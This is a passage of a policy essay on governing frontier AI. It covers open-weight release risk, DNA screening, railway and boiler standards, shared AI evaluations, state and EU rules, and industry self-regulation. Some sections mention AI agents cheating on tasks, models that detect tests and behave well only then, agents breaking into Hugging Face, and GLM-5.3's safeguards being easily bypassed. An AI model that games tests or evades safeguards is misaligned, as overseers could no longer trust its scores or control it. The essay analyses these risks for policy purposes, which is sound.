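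That is a small reduction for a model that anyone can download. Facts about a particular hazard may be easier to leave out than a skill that grows from general ability, and a model that can repair programs can already do much of what an attacker needs. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments used very different models and tests.

### What a release adds to what is already available

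Almost any useful technology helps some criminals, so a model's potential to help them doesn't settle whether to release it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open-weight models or a search engine. An assessor has to identify a specific threat and establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. The next steps are to look for evidence that the release makes the threat worse and to ask how hard the added danger would be to defend against. The paper reports that, for most kinds of misuse, nobody had done enough research to complete these steps.

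OpenAI used a version of the test for its 2025 open-weight release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, and in biology it did at most slightly better than open-weight models already public. OpenAI released the weights partly because of this result.

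How much a release helps criminals depends heavily on what counts as already available. Moonshot defends its release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying that the model is less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But a closed model is a fair baseline only to the extent that criminals can misuse it. A criminal who uses one has to get past its filters and may lose the account, while one who downloads Kimi faces neither obstacle.

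Risk can also accumulate when each release is compared only with the models already public. Suppose a government permits any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than two percentage points over those models. Ten releases that each add two points would all pass, but together they would raise the chance by 20 points. Also comparing each release with the models that were public on a fixed date would reveal the total increase since then.

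GLM-5.3 is the strongest recent test of these arguments. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai planned to use that time to test and strengthen the safeguards and give selected security partners access. An AI governance researcher told Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

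Z.ai argued that open-source programmers and small security teams should have the same defensive tools as large companies, and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument. Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack because safeguards blocked the leading American models from helping. A closed model's filters can't always distinguish a victim from an attacker, and the victim may not have time to apply for special access.

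Z.ai also accepted that it could not control how people changed GLM-5.3 after release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never got past those of the protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 benefits defenders too.

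Open-source projects often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. In Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use fixes for the Firefox browser to work out the flaws and build attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. Programmers had good reasons to publish those fixes openly, but doing so was safer when an expert needed much longer to turn a fix into an attack.

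GLM-5.3's release doesn't seem to have caused a disaster so far. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a defender of open models, reconsiders an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert had seen little public sign of change, but PHP's emergency and a run of other serious flaws followed. Lambert still expects open models to bring trouble sooner rather than cause a new kind of catastrophe, but is "nervous about it", and notes that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack.

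Two months without a known catastrophe is limited evidence of safety, since victims may not have noticed break-ins and criminals may need time to adopt a new tool. It does count against the most alarming predictions, but it does not show how much harm a release does by causing trouble sooner than it would otherwise have come.

Suppose a new model can find 600 flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access repair 100 a month. If attackers get an equally good model on the same day, they can exploit all 600 flaws. If they get it three months later, 300 remain, and after six months none do. An early release therefore lets attackers exploit flaws that defenders would otherwise have repaired first. In practice, maintainers have been repairing flaws far more slowly than AI finds them, so delay now achieves much less than it could.

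By the same reasoning, the closed companies can accomplish only so much alone. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones and that restricting one closed model could no longer keep such abilities from attackers. But the debate is not moot if defenders make good use of the months before open-weight models catch up.

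Misuse is only one of the dangers to consider when assessing marginal risk. Releasing a model's weights also makes it harder for a few companies or one government to monopolise powerful AI. Nobody has found a convincing way to weigh a somewhat higher chance of cyberattacks against a somewhat lower chance of concentrated power, and people who disagree about open weights often differ on which danger they fear more.

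### China's draft export controls

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's government may have more influence than any other government over what the public can download. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but exempts access by foreigners through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said that preventing misuse was one of its aims and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

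The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, which makes sense because no licence can recall it. Open-source exports would get a simplified licence, which could still give officials a chance to stop a release before it became irreversible, though it isn't clear how they would use that power. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

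### How DNA companies control access

Laboratories all over the world develop medicines and vaccines using custom-made DNA, which they order by sending a company the sequence they want. Somebody could also try to order part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. The companies can decide on each order separately, so they can refuse some and still fill others.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen both customers and orders. In customer screening, a company confirms that the buyer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for the product. In sequence screening, software compares the order with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, an expert examines the order and may refuse it or ask the customer to explain it.

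In 2009 several leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compete on price and speed, but they follow a common protocol to screen for dangerous orders and share a database of sequences from regulated organisms. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

If 80% of orders go to companies that screen, an honest scientist's order will usually be checked, but a person who wants something dangerous will look for a company that doesn't screen. Screening also costs money and occasionally delays innocent customers, so a provider that skips it can be cheaper and faster, while the danger falls on everyone. Governments have mostly relied on guidance, which doesn't remove that advantage.

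Companies that do screen orders can also miss suspicious ones. With the FBI's approval, Edison, Toner and Esvelt of MIT placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in 2023, and 36 of 38 providers filled them. The fragments were harmless on their own, but the companies should have noticed that they came from the virus.

A more encouraging case began the same year, when researchers at Microsoft suspected that AI tools for designing proteins could create altered versions of harmful proteins that screening software would not recognise. Wittmann and colleagues then generated more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins on a computer, without making any of them, and tested four screening tools on them (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, 2025).

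One tool missed more than three quarters of the altered sequences. The researchers told screening companies and biosecurity experts in confidence, and they spent about ten months developing and distributing fixes before anything was published. Afterwards the tools flagged an average of 97% of the sequences that seemed most likely to work like the original proteins. The improvement was large, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first is for the weakest tool and all the altered sequences. The remaining 3% still matters, and computer predictions can't show for certain which altered proteins would be harmful.

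The scientists wanted to let others check their work without giving everyone the means to repeat the evasion. The article is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and some of the code. It sorts the material by how dangerous it is, and reviews who is asking and why before granting access. TETRA's secrecy had hidden the weakness from users, whereas these researchers told the public about the problem and withheld only what an attacker would need.

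The arrangement relied on a few toolmakers who could fix the gap for many DNA companies at once. It did nothing about providers that don't screen, because they weren't using a screening tool.

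## Common standards, common tests and compatible rules

The leading DNA companies follow the same screening protocol, but a buyer with bad intentions can go to a company that doesn't. If the protocol were compulsory, no company could win orders by checking less. Common standards can also make one company's equipment fit another's, so nobody has to improvise connections between them. They also let buyers and regulators compare results.

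### How American freight cars came to fit together

In the 1880s, American railway workers joined freight cars with a link and pin. A worker stood between two cars as they rolled together, guided an iron link into a socket with one hand, pulled it away before the cars met, and dropped in a pin with the other. Workers called the device the "man killer", according to the International Labour Office's *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*.

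In 1873 Eli Janney patented a safer coupler that worked like two hooked hands. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* recounts that the Pennsylvania Railroad adopted it for passenger cars in 1876 but kept the link and pin on its 13,697 freight cars. Passenger cars rarely left their owner's lines, while freight cars travelled all over the country in other companies' trains. If a railway paid for safer freight couplers, many of them would protect other companies' workers, and its own workers would still have to handle other railways' old ones.

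A new coupler also did little good until most cars had one. If a share *p* of cars have it and cars meet at random, both cars in a pair have it with probability *p*². Both cars would have it in only 6% of pairs when a quarter of all cars do, and in 44% when two thirds do.

Railways had a similar problem with air brakes, which spared brakemen from climbing along the roofs of moving cars to turn a hand brake on each one. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, found that because companies exchanged cars, each railway had limited freedom to adopt the new brakes, and that most adopted them only after the industry had developed ways to coordinate technical changes.

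Accidents also cost employers little. Aldrich writes in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that around 1900 only about half of fatally injured American workers or their families received any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

The Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who looked after the railways' cars, put off choosing a standard coupler year after year. By 1887 inventors had taken out more than 4,000 coupler patents, and having so many choices made the decision harder. That year the association recommended Janney's type. In 1888 the firm that made Janney's couplers gave up part of a patent so that anyone could make couplers that would lock with them, which made the design close to an open standard. But nobody had to use it, and fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety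 couplers that year.

By then several states had their own coupler laws. In *Prevention of Railroad Accidents*, McChord (1913) argued that these laws had made matters worse because they led railways to fit different couplers for different states. McChord was a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, which had campaigned for a national law.

Congress passed that law, the Safety Appliance Act, in March 1893. From 1898, railways that carried goods between states would have to use cars that coupled automatically on impact and that workers could uncouple without stepping between them. Each train also needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed from the locomotive. Congress let the railways' association choose a standard height for the bars that carried the couplers, but the ICC would choose if the association missed its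 deadline. A railway could refuse another company's cars if they broke the rules.

The railways weren't ready by 1898, partly because of a long depression, and two extensions moved the deadline to August 1900. The brake rule was also too vague to enforce, since nobody could say how many cars were "sufficient". In 1903 Congress set a minimum of 50% of the cars in each train, which the ICC later raised to 85%.

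### How much the law added

Far fewer workers died or lost fingers in coupling accidents after the law. The table's casualty figures come from McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, and cover only trainmen. The shares of locomotives and cars with automatic couplers come from the International Labour Office.

| Year to June | Rolling stock with automatic couplers | Trainmen killed while coupling | Trainmen injured while coupling | Casualties per 1,000 trainmen |
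|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 25% | 310 | 8,753 | 50 |
| 1894 | 27% | 181 | 5,539 | 36 |
| 1898 | 67% | 182 | 5,290 | 32 |
| 1900 | 94% | 188 | 3,803 | 21 |
| 1902 | 98% | 141 | 2,457 | 12 |
| 1906 | 99% | 266 | 3,590 | 14 |

McChord's figures cover all railway employees. In 1893 coupling accidents killed 433 of them and injured 11,277. In 1911 these accidents killed 209 and injured 2,966, although the railways were carrying more than twice as much freight. McDonald warns that early accident records are patchy because railways did not report accidents in a standard way.

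It is harder to say how much of this improvement the law caused. Aldrich notes that railways had begun installing the new equipment after 1888, partly because it raised productivity, and describes the law as a boost to a process already under way. Some railways were far ahead of the law. By 1891, 75% to 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to a historical note published by Stanford University.

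The timing suggests the boost was large. The share of rolling stock with automatic couplers rose by only about seven percentage points between 1893 and 1895, then by 63 points in the next five years, as the deadlines passed. But new equipment often spreads faster once many companies have it, and the depression may have delayed purchases that railways would have made anyway.

The couplers can't explain the whole fall in casualties either. The casualty rate dropped from 50 to 36 per thousand trainmen in the year after the law passed, when hardly any more cars had the new couplers. That is more than a third of the total improvement up to 1902. The depression probably helped, because railways with less traffic hire fewer beginners, who get hurt more often. Between 1894 and 1898 the share of rolling stock with automatic couplers more than doubled, yet the casualty rate barely moved, possibly because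 workers were handling many mixed pairs of old and new couplers. In 1908, when Britain was considering a change of its own, a British official asked how the railways would deal with this risk of accidents during the transition.

Britain never made that change, and coupling was safer there. The International Labour Office calculated that coupling accidents killed 0.02 per thousand British railway employees a year shortly before the First World War, against 0.14 in the United States, where nearly every car had an automatic coupler. British workers joined goods wagons with a hooked pole from beside the track, so automatic couplers were not the only way to keep people out from between the cars. The link and pin was exceptionally dangerous, and almost any replacement would have helped if all the railways had adopted the same one.

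The law probably brought the change forward by some years and saved many lives, but it doesn't account for the whole fall from 50 to 12. The law also needed enforcement. ICC inspectors found defects in about 312 of every 1,000 cars they examined in 1904 and in 45 of every 1,000 in 1911.

### How a private boiler code became law

Congress wrote the coupler requirement and left one measurement to the industry. Engineers wrote almost the whole standard for steam boilers, and governments later made it compulsory.

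Boilers exploded 159 times in the United States in 1880, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME began that year as a place for engineers to exchange technical information. In March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. According to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*, Massachusetts appointed a five-man board to write boiler rules, which it published in 1908. Other states and cities had different rules, so a manufacturer might have to build the same boiler in several ways.

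ASME set up a committee in 1911 and published a single code in 1915. It could not enforce the code, but most American states and Canadian provinces eventually wrote it into law. In 1919 the chief inspectors of states and cities began to organise a national board, because a common code achieves little if inspectors interpret it differently.

A state can adopt an engineering code into law in one sentence. The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* requires boilers to meet the ASME standards, or other recognised engineering standards, in effect when they were made. For some other standards, it names a specific edition, such as a 2019 edition for refrigeration. Naming an edition prevents a private committee from changing the law without the state's agreement, but the law may become outdated until the state adopts a newer edition.

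AI has no equivalent of the boiler code, though the standards body the leading companies are planning might try to write one. California's SB 53 leaves room for such a code by requiring large developers to explain how they use national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

### Common tests for AI

AI developers and governments have made more progress on shared tests. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations of AI models. An evaluation in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them (including which tools it may use), and a "scorer" that grades the result. A government evaluator can therefore run the same test as a company instead of rebuilding it from a description or relying on the company's reported score.

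Using the same software doesn't guarantee comparable results. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a hacking task at each attempt. If one evaluator allows a single attempt and another allows ten, and the attempts are independent, the first will report a success rate of 30% and the second 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only the scores might think they describe different models. A common test has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed as carefully as the questions. A mistake in a shared scorer would also distort everyone's results at once.

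If the settings are fixed, one tester can compare agents from different developers. Suppose it runs three agents through the same 25 scenarios and counts how often each cheats on its task. The first cheats in 1% of runs, the second in 4% and the third in 50%.

With 25 scenarios, small differences may mean little. If each scenario counts equally, an agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, so the gap between the first two agents could come from a single scenario. The gap between 4% and 50% is much harder to dismiss, because an agent that cheats in half of its runs must cheat in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios.

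A comparison like this can reduce what developers gain from being careless. Askell and colleagues argued that customers put little pressure on AI companies because they can't judge how safe a model is. If a tester published results like these, a business choosing an agent to handle its accounts could see which ones cheat most often and avoid them.

### How a common test wears out

Once a score affects sales, developers have a reason to improve the score as well as the product. In 2012, for example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their designs and the ratings improved. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating for the driver's side, and only one did well enough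 to earn the top rating again.

The test had made drivers safer, but the rating had become a poor guide to the rest of the car because some manufacturers had strengthened only the part that the institute hit.

The same thing can happen with an AI model. Suppose a model cheats in 200 out of 1,000 kinds of situation, and a published test covers 100 of the 1,000, including 20 in which it cheats. The developer trains the model until it passes all 100, and its measured cheating rate falls from 20% to zero. If the training fixed only those situations, the model still cheats in 180 of the 1,000, or 18%. If the training taught it not to cheat at all, the true rate is zero. The test result is the same in both cases, so somebody has to test the model on situations it wasn't trained on to tell them apart.

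This may already be affecting capability tests, which could explain why open-weight models lag further behind when the questions are private. Safety tests are also harder because some models can detect when they are being tested, so a model might learn to behave well only when a situation looks like a test.

Testers can slow the decay by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to spot a badly designed scenario, and replacing scenarios makes this year's scores harder to compare with last year's. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some retired scenarios, keep the current ones private, and run old and new versions side by side for a while, so people can tell whether a model has improved or the test has become easier.

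### What four sets of AI rules require

Developers that sell the same model everywhere must also deal with several governments. Three American states and the European Union now have broadly similar rules for the most capable models. All of them call for a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and control the most serious risks.

| | Takes effect | Safety framework | Outside checks |
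|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | No compulsory audit, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish it and follow it | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Publish it and follow it | An independent audit every year, from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | August 2025 | Give it to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish a summary where this is needed to deal with the risks | Independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |

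The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it meets its legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show this in some other way.

One framework could satisfy most of what the three states ask for, because New York and Illinois built on California's approach. The EU would need additions. Its code covers large-scale manipulation of people, for instance, while California's law is about catastrophes above a set number of casualties or amount of damage. The European version can also contain details that would be unsafe to publish. A developer could therefore keep one master document and prepare a public version for the states and a fuller, confidential one for Brussels. (The deadlines for reporting incidents differ too, but a company can usually meet them all by keeping to the shortest.)

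An audit is harder to reuse. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes the Illinois requirement as independent verification of a developer's key disclosures. The EU code calls for outsiders to evaluate the model itself. An auditor might find that a company kept all the weak promises in its framework, while an evaluator might find that the same company's model is dangerous. Neither check can replace the other, although the same firm could do both in one visit.

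The rules also differ in which models they cover. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore face the EU's strictest duties and none of California's. A developer could also bring a model below California's threshold by training it more efficiently, without making it any safer.

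These laws set a much lower minimum standard than the Safety Appliance Act did. Congress told railways what a coupler had to do, whereas California mostly requires developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. A developer can be penalised for breaking its framework, but not simply for having an unambitious one. Publication does let outsiders compare the frameworks and criticise the weak ones, and it makes an ambitious framework harder to abandon quietly.

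### Whether the rules should be the same everywhere

Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants states to copy one another until they create a national standard in practice, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". The shared rules would cover published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and the federal government would test the most advanced models. Lehane warns that a patchwork of state laws would be difficult to enforce, confuse consumers, and take money away from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies.

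The point about small companies is the weakest part of this argument, because the heaviest duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The other points have some merit. A team that spends a month rewriting the same information for a fourth regulator has a month less to test models. Different definitions also make it harder for regulators to combine what they learn. And if one place has no rules, a developer could do its riskiest work there.

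But some duplication is useful. Suppose an audit costs $3 million and finds 60% of a company's serious faults. Four identical audits for four governments would cost $12 million and still find 60%. If the audits used different methods, and the faults they missed were unrelated, together they would find about 97% (1 − 0.4⁴) for the same $12 million. Governments should therefore accept each other's audits when the work is the same, but if they require every auditor to use a single method, they lose the chance to find faults that method misses.

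Different rules also let governments experiment. If every state had been required to copy California's 2025 law, Illinois couldn't have added compulsory audits. From 2028, other states will be able to see whether those audits find anything important before deciding whether to require them. A mistake in a common rule, such as a badly chosen computing threshold, would let the same models escape regulation everywhere the rule applied.

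A uniform national rule would let companies concentrate their lobbying on Congress. If they persuaded it to pass a weak law that overrode the states, no stronger state law would remain. Lehane supports audits and whistleblower protections, so OpenAI isn't openly asking for the weakest rule. But he also calls additions beyond the core list "policy creep", and compulsory audits were themselves an addition to California's law.

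A common standard can also be difficult to leave. European railways could exchange wagons because their hand-operated couplings matched. In the 1920s, opponents of automatic couplers warned that a change would disrupt traffic and be enormously expensive. The International Labour Office counted about 225 coupling deaths a year in eleven European countries then. Most European freight trains still use hand-operated couplings. No railway could easily switch alone, because its wagons would no longer connect with its neighbours'.

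The coupler laws are the best historical argument against a patchwork of state laws, but they apply to only part of the problem with AI. Different state laws were dangerous on the railways because workers had to join equipment that didn't fit. If Illinois requires an audit and New York doesn't, a developer has more work to do, but the mismatch itself doesn't injure anyone. The case for uniformity is strongest where organisations have to exchange information. The closest AI equivalents of the coupler are therefore the definition of an incident, the format of a report and the settings of a test. For strictness, a national minimum that states may exceed would prevent havens and still allow experiments like the one in Illinois.

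## When an industry polices itself

A common standard changes little if companies can ignore it. Governments can enforce one by law, but an industry can also try self-regulation, writing and enforcing rules for its own members. This is difficult because each company would like its rivals to obey strictly while it keeps some freedom for itself.

Suppose a company saves *s* a year by skimping on safety. Inspectors catch it with probability *q*, and it then pays a penalty *F*. Skimping also adds δ to the yearly chance of a disaster that would turn the public against the whole industry, which would cost the company *H*. The company does better by obeying if

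*q* × *F* + δ × *H* ≥ *s*

Suppose a company can save $10 million by skimping on safety, but doing so adds one in a thousand to the chance of a disaster that would cost it $4 billion. The added risk has an expected cost of $4 million, so the company still comes out $6 million ahead. If inspectors catch half of the offenders, the penalty must be at least $12 million to cancel that gain. If companies report on themselves and nobody checks, the chance of being caught is close to zero and hardly any penalty is large enough.

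The other members have a much stronger interest in preventing one company from skimping. If 50 of them would also lose $4 billion each, the skimping costs them a combined $200 million a year on average, so they would gladly pay for inspectors.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted, though little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had made the same mistake and corrected it in time, but no clear warning had reached Three Mile Island.

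By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them had joined. INPO circulates reports of incidents and accredits training programmes, but its main tool is inspection. Roughly every two years, a team of about 20 people spends two weeks at a plant, watching the control room, maintenance work and training exercises. Some of the team are experienced staff on loan from other companies' plants, so they know what a well-run plant looks like and can take ideas back to their own.

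INPO then grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5. It keeps the grades and the full reports from the public so that staff will speak frankly. An anti-nuclear group sued to obtain reports INPO had given the government, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the reports could stay confidential.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO for the book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could put all of them out of business. They also have a financial stake in one another's safety, because US law makes every operator contribute to a shared compensation fund after a major accident at any reactor. The contribution can now exceed $150 million for each reactor an operator runs.

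Rees describes how INPO turned this shared fear into pressure on individual chief executives. Once a year it gathered them in one room and showed them everybody's grades, by name. An executive whose plant did badly had to sit among peers who knew he was endangering their companies.

Poor grades also cost operators money. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. They set it up after the owner of Three Mile Island found that it had $300 million of property cover for a clean-up costing about $1 billion.

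Embarrassment and premiums weren't always enough to make managers act. INPO complained for years about lax discipline at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, but the managers of its operator, Philadelphia Electric, did little about it. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning assessment, and the chairman and the president soon left.

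Rees takes the episode as evidence that INPO's authority rests partly on the NRC. Operators listen to INPO because the alternative is the NRC, which can close a plant. NRC inspectors can also read INPO's reports at the plants, so an operator can't assume that a bad report will stay within the industry.

### How much safer the plants became

In 1980 the typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times because something had gone wrong. By 2000 it did so less than once a year. The NRC's count of significant safety events fell from about 0.9 per reactor in 1989 to less than 0.1 by the late 1990s. The plants also became more productive, generating 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000.

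It isn't clear how much of this INPO caused. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Rees relied mainly on interviews and documents, which are good evidence of how the pressure worked but can't show how many accidents it prevented.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. About a centimetre of metal was holding back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO's teams nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

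For most of the period Rees studied, the operators were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers. Around 2000, electric utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that compete to sell power. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with those that stayed with regulated utilities. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved. Competition therefore doesn't have to ruin such an arrangement, although by then INPO was 20 years old and the NRC still oversaw every plant.

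### Chemical makers after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the business. Like Three Mile Island, the disaster damaged a whole industry's reputation. In 1988 the American chemical makers' trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had started.

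Every member of the association had to accept codes of practice on subjects such as pollution, transport and the safe running of plants. But members assessed their own progress, and the association didn't require outside certification until the 2000s. By 2000 it had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal register of toxic emissions to follow more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996, and compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected of a plant of its size in its line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, understandably, since they had the worst reputations to repair. But members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began.

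A comparison like this can mislead if the companies that joined would have improved slowly anyway. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this problem in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), a study of 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. To separate the effect of membership from existing differences between firms, they used factors that made a firm more likely to join but should not have affected its pollution directly. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the average member lost more than three years of normal progress.

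Members may have relied on the programme's good name instead of improving. Or they may have measured their emissions more carefully, since companies report their own figures to the register.

*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found the opposite result for accidents. Using the same plants and a similar method, it estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so managers have good reason to use better ways of running a plant when they learn them, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, sharing good practice was enough where companies suffered much of the harm themselves, but not where outsiders did. Both this estimate and the one for pollution depend on the researchers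 having corrected properly for which firms joined.

### What separated the two

Five differences seem likely to matter.

- **Inspection.** INPO sent people who could recognise a badly run plant, while chemical companies marked themselves.
- **Consequences.** A bad grade from INPO reached rival chief executives and the insurer. A chemical company that ignored the codes could expect little to happen.
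- **A regulator.** The NRC could close a plant that INPO had failed to reform. Chemical plants had regulators too, but much of their pollution was legal and no agency enforced the codes.
- **Membership.** Every nuclear operator belonged to INPO. Most of the firms in the chemical studies were outside Responsible Care, and some of them could sell to the same customers without its costs.
- **A shared fate.** Nuclear operators expected to suffer from one another's accidents and, as monopolies, could not gain customers from them.

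Two industries are too few to show which of these mattered most, and the evidence for INPO is a long improvement with several possible causes. Still, the first three raise *q* or *F* in the inequality, and both were very low under Responsible Care.

### The brokers' regulator as a model for AI

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans that the heads of the three leading AI companies proposed in 2026, each modelled on a different institution. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, like the FAA. OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the IAEA. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, as his model.

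FINRA writes rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees and overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to join. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the business, but the SEC has to approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

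These powers have not always been enough. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reviewed how FINRA had handled Allen Stanford, who had run a fraud of about $7 billion. Several people had warned FINRA years earlier, but its staff had doubted whether the certificates Stanford was selling were securities, and so whether FINRA had authority over them. An AI body could have the same problem if its rules cover only "frontier" models and a developer disputes whether its model is one.

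Hassabis published the proposal on 14 July. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, the body would write test procedures and carry out the tests with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. Companies would submit models voluntarily at first, but passing could later become a condition of selling in the United States. The government would oversee the body, as the SEC oversees FINRA.

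In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By then, the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the order had stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, which cites The Information. The White House told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government did any more.

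Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI with no government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, certify outside auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises. The working group has not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to others, including the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers.

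Only the three founders are certain to be members. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments, though the authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, was among the people under discussion for its leadership, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was one possible scientific adviser. The working group had not approached everyone on its list. The companies had not publicly announced a launch by the first week of December.

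Without the SEC's role, the plan copies only half of FINRA. Brokers obey FINRA because they can't do business without joining it and because a government agency backs its decisions. A body that companies can decline to join, and whose rules no agency enforces, is more like the chemical makers' association of the 1990s.

### The White House accord

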